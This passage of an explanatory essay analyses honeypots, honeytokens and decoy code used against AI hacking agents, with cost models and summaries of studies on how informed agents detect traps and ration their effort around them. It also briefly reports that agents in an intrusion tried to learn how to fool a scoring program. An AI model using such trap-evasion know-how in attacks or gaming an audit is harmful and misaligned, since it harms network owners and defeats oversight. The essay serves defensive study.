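A check seldom changes what the intruder does when fakes are rare, and seldom finds a key worth using when nearly all are fake. It is most useful in between, where the intruder could easily be wrong whether it trusts a key or rejects it. Gans proves that this result holds for any private test that gives the intruder some information, including an unreliable test.

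The defender's best strategy depends on how much a check costs the intruder. The results for different costs assume that a check is perfectly accurate and sets off no alarm. If a check costs 40 in this example, no intruder will run one, and the defender can keep the share of fakes at 63%.

If a check has a moderate cost of 20, an intruder facing that share of fakes would check every key and use only the real ones. To prevent this, the defender has to cut the share to 36%, where checking is no longer worthwhile. The intruder then uses keys without checking them, but being able to check has raised its expected gain from zero to about 40 per key.

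When checking costs little, tempting the intruder may no longer be worthwhile for the defender. At a checking cost of 5, the share of fakes would have to fall to 9%, and the defender would suffer about ten real break-ins for each one it detected. Gans finds that the defender may do better to concentrate its fakes where they discourage attacks. In the example, an intruder stops bothering to check once there are more than 18 fakes for each real key. A defender with 300 fakes could protect 16 real keys this way but would have to leave the rest exposed. Deterrence therefore takes many fakes, and it takes more as the checking cost falls. At a cost of 1, the defender would need more than 94 for each real key.

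Gans also warns against judging safety by the number of alerts. In one example, a defender has 100 real keys and 300 fakes, too many to mix in with the real keys without scaring the intruder off. It puts the surplus fakes in a separate group that nobody trusts. If checks cost 40, about 173 fakes can stay among the real keys, and intruders who use every key in the mixed group set off 173 alerts. If checks cost 20, only 57 fakes can stay. Alerts fall by two thirds, but intruders still use all 100 real keys. A security team that saw only the alerts might believe attacks were becoming less common.

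The model assumes an intruder that weighs its chances correctly and acts accordingly. Language models do not reliably do this. Those in *Hacking the Hackers* usually attacked a trap even after identifying it. But they lost nothing by attacking, and operators can change how their agents respond to a suspected trap.

### Agents that know what to look for

In September 2026, *Rouxii*, a paper by three researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, compared two versions of an attacking agent that used the same models and tools on the same networks. Only one version's instructions explained how to read known signs of deception. Across three models, eleven network setups and 1,544 attack reports, the uninformed version correctly identified 19% of the honeypots and the informed version 97%. For honeypots that imitate industrial equipment, the figures were 11% and 97%.

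The uninformed agents saw almost identical evidence to the informed ones but did not interpret it as a sign of deception. This suggests that much of these honeypots' protection came from the attacker's ignorance, which the agent's operator can remove with a few paragraphs of text.

A check this good is almost as useful to the attacker as a perfect one. The agents mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. With *q* at 0.8 and the same values as before, an attacker that follows the informed agent's verdicts expects to gain

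0.2 × 0.993 × 95 − 0.8 × 0.03 × 55 ≈ 17.5

before paying for the check, compared with 19 for a perfect one. If the check catches only 19% of fakes, about 77% of the systems that pass it are still fake. That is above the 63% at which attacking stops being worthwhile, so the attacker should stay out. In this example, the added knowledge turns a deterred attacker into an active one.

The 97% comes from three widely used open-source honeypots whose weaknesses researchers had already published. An agent given the same instructions might do much worse against a decoy that nobody has described. The 0.7% may also be too low for a company network, where thousands of old and badly configured systems can look suspicious without being decoys.

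An agent that correctly identifies a honeypot may still be detected, because it usually has to contact a system to examine it, and a honeypot can record that contact. Such a record means little on the public internet, where automated scans are constant, but inside a company network it may be enough to warn the defender.

An agent can also use its suspicions to choose targets. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave an agent a pool of 20 machines, 12 of them real and vulnerable and 8 of them honeypots. The agent had a limited number of tokens and had to decide which machines to enter and when to give up on one. Its policy was to reject the most suspicious machines at the start, rank the others and reassess each machine after breaking in. It ranked machines by weighing the seriousness of each one's flaw against the risk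 that it was a honeypot, much as the decision rule weighs *V* against *L*.

Xie and colleagues found that agents following this policy could use their budget effectively to break into machines in the pool. The agents held back from individual machines because they suspected a trap, as a defender seeking deterrence would hope. But they used the tokens they saved on real machines nearby, so their caution made the overall attack more efficient.

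The setup favoured the attacker in some ways. Most of the honeypots were well-known systems, and the researchers configured the real machines so that one of the agent's checks would distinguish them from the honeypots. On a company's network, tight restrictions might make real machines and honeypots give the same result on that check.

### Decoys that resist checking

A defender can use a real system as the decoy. *SoK*, a review of research on honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), notes that the most convincing honeypots are generally real systems. Because the software is genuine, inspecting it cannot expose the decoy, and the attacker would have to work out what the machine is for. However, real systems take more resources to run, and an intruder who takes one over can do real damage with it.

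Simulated systems are cheaper and safer. Since 2022 many researchers have tried to make them convincing by having a language model invent their responses. Bridges and colleagues conclude that these systems still have fundamental limitations that will give them away to an intelligent attacker. But they consider AI agents a more suitable target than skilled humans, because a simulation could occupy an agent for a long time and run up its operator's bill.

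Another approach is to make the check itself raise the alarm. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes the classic example, which Juels and Rivest called honeywords. A company stores several scrambled passwords for each account, only one of which is real. A thief who steals the list and unscrambles it has no way to recognise the real password except by trying to log in, and a wrong choice alerts the company. If checking a fake costs the attacker the same 50 as using it, the expected gain in the opening example becomes

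0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 50 − *t* = −21 − *t*.

The attacker should now stay out even if *t* is zero. *L* matters again because the attacker can no longer learn the truth without risking the loss.

This protection depends on the fakes looking exactly like the real thing. According to *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), an attacker who picks at random from *m* real keys and *k* fakes touches a fake with probability

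*k* / (*m* + *k*),

which is 80% for two real keys and eight fakes. But the probability can collapse if something else on the network reveals which key is in use. A defender can copy the format of a real key perfectly and still forget that real keys leave traces elsewhere.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RedHerring, a system that protects source code from agents that search it for flaws. The team first studied 300 runs of such agents and found that confirming a suspected flaw took about 11 times as much effort as suspecting one. An average run suspected 32 flaws and started checking 24, and agents abandoned 63% of the checks they started. RedHerring adds harmless code that resembles known flaws but is mathematically hard to check, so that agents spend their limited effort on it.

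The dangerous-looking part of the code runs only under a condition that no input can meet. One version relies on remainders that square numbers can never leave. For example, no whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. This is easy to confirm if you know that 15 is 3 × 5, because such a square would also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and squares only ever leave 0 or 1. RedHerring replaces 15 with the product of two very large primes. The defender chose the primes and can confirm at once that the condition is impossible. The attacker sees only the product, and working out whether any input can meet the condition is a famously hard problem without the primes.

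Zhang and colleagues tested RedHerring on 33 open-source projects with five models, giving the agents the same budget with and without decoys. The agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws with decoys present. An agent told to expect decoys changed its search strategy but still found 37.2% fewer than an equally informed agent searching the original code. This result is unusual because most decoys lose much of their value once the attacker learns how they work.

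An agent could guess that a strange condition is a decoy without solving it. Zhang and colleagues disguise the conditions as ordinary input processing, so an agent that skipped all similar code would miss real flaws too. A larger budget would still let the agent check more of the real code, so RedHerring degrades an attack more clearly than it deters one. It would also waste the time of researchers who look for flaws to report them. RedHerring doesn't apply directly to passwords or records, which contain no condition for the attacker to solve.

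### Where greater capability leads

Better agents should be able to check more cheaply, and they can share what they learn. If developing a method to recognise one kind of decoy costs *F*, and applying it costs 1 each time, an operator who uses it on *n* networks pays

*t* = *F*/*n* + 1

per network. With *F* at 1,000, a single attack would not justify the expense. In the opening example, where the attacker returns once *t* falls below 19, the method pays for itself at 56 networks. Groups that share an attack tool could reach that number in a day.

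Defenders often make sharing easy by installing the same decoy everywhere. *Rouxii* cites an older survey that found 7,605 honeypots on the internet, 27% of which nobody had updated in the previous 31 months. A published method for recognising a honeypot keeps working on every copy that its owner has not fixed. If each company's decoys differed, the attacker would have to spend something like *F* again on each company. RedHerring does this by generating new parameters for every decoy, so an attacker who solves one learns nothing about the next. Language models also make it easier to vary decoys, since they can write a different set of plausible files for each network.

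Evidence that more capable agents can see through deception is mixed so far. OpenAI's Astra was the model least affected by Tracebit's October traps, but its average run still cost $21.77 in model fees with the traps, compared with $5.55 without them, and it completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. Each objective therefore cost about $20 instead of $2.30. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts and verify them, but the Gingerbread House still diverted most attacks.

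A check may also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Even a very capable agent can't tell from a stolen note alone whether the supplier's address in it is right. It needs a second source, and the defender controls most of the sources on the victim's network. A more capable agent is better at noticing contradictions between them, but a defender with an equally capable model can look for the same contradictions and remove them before the attack.

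Economists and engineers studied this contest before language models were used for hacking. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds an imperfect detector to a game between a deceiver and its target, and finds that the target benefits when the detector is more accurate. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that, in a related model, the ability to detect honeypots always helped the attacker and, under some conditions, also helped the defender.

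One way this could happen is by disguising real systems as honeypots, which the survey also discusses. The disguise has no effect on an attacker that can't detect honeypots. An agent that has learned the signs of a honeypot would probably skip a real server that displayed them, just as Tracebit's agents abandoned real targets that a fake report had labelled as canaries. The defender would then benefit from the agent's skill at recognising traps. This would stop working once agents learned to look for further evidence, and disguising a working server could interfere with its normal use.

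### Doubt about everything on the network

The possibility of traps everywhere might deter a capable attacker, even if no single trap would. Gans suggested this in a newsletter in August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that honeytokens "may punch well above their weight" because agents that fear being caught will be more cautious.

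That paper models the agents in the incident as a large population. In its model, an audit that the agents believe in and can reach gives them a reason to attack it. The agents at Hugging Face did much the same when they tried to learn how to fool the scoring program. Honeytokens avoid this problem by raising the perceived risk of detection without giving agents a single place to attack. But the model treats that perceived risk as a known constant, while a real agent would lower its estimate after touching a hundred files without consequence.

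Small doubts can add up when an attack depends on many pieces of information. Suppose the attacker has to rely on *n* items, each of which has an independent probability *e* of being false, and a single false item ruins the attack. The chance of hitting poison is then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 5%, a single item would not deter an attacker. With 10 items, *q* is 0.40, and with 20 it is 0.64, just above the 0.63 at which the attacker in the example should stay away.

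Checks weaken this kind of deterrence too. If the attacker can check all 20 items before it attacks, it expects to gain about 34 before paying for the checks, so it will go ahead if each check costs less than 1.70. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't replace a false item with a true one. An agent that finds a fake password can often look for a real one, whereas an attack on a factory's machinery might fail because of one wrong measurement. Doubt spread across many items should therefore work best against complicated attacks in which mistakes are serious and hard to correct.

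Attackers will also keep doubting what they find only if they meet decoys often enough, and they have little reason to expect them in an ordinary company. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) notes that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require deception, and that several earlier waves of interest in it faded. Decoys may be more common among industrial systems. *Rouxii* cites a census of about 150,000 such devices on the internet, which estimated that roughly one in five was a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. But an attacker who puts *q* at that rate, 0.2, still expects to gain 65 in the example.

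Adding decoys might have little effect until there are enough to make attacking no longer worthwhile, and then a large effect. In an example from *Deception by Design* (2015), this happens when the share of honeypots rises from 40% to 41%, and the defender's payoff improves sharply. Real attackers have different thresholds, so the overall change would be more gradual. Zeltser notes that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published its first detailed guide to using decoys in 2026, which might lead more defenders to use them.

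Doubt can also help the defender even when it doesn't keep attackers away. Bridges and colleagues argue that attackers who suspect a honeypot will check before using a valuable secret technique, and will try less valuable, known attacks first. That slows them down and may spare the defender the worst attack. But an operator who relies on public tools such as ARTEX has no secret technique to protect.

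An agent that doubts everything becomes a poor attacker. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) compares four types of AI agent attacking a honeypot that imitated industrial controls. Two types volunteered information about themselves almost every time. A third was more secretive, but in 55% of cases it kept attacking after meeting resistance, which gave the honeypot more chances to extract information. Only the most suspicious type escaped, by giving up and staying silent, and it was the least effective.

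An agent that gives up is an excellent result for the defender of a real network. But an operator can tell its agents to ignore their doubts. General doubt would therefore have to deter the operator, who might find the attack worthwhile even if many runs failed.

Spreading doubt is also risky for the defender, because its employees and AI agents read the same files and may trust a fake, as the legitimate agent in *Optional Traps* did. A company that plants fakes widely needs a reliable way for its own people and software to recognise them, and an attacker who steals that method can check everything with almost no effort.
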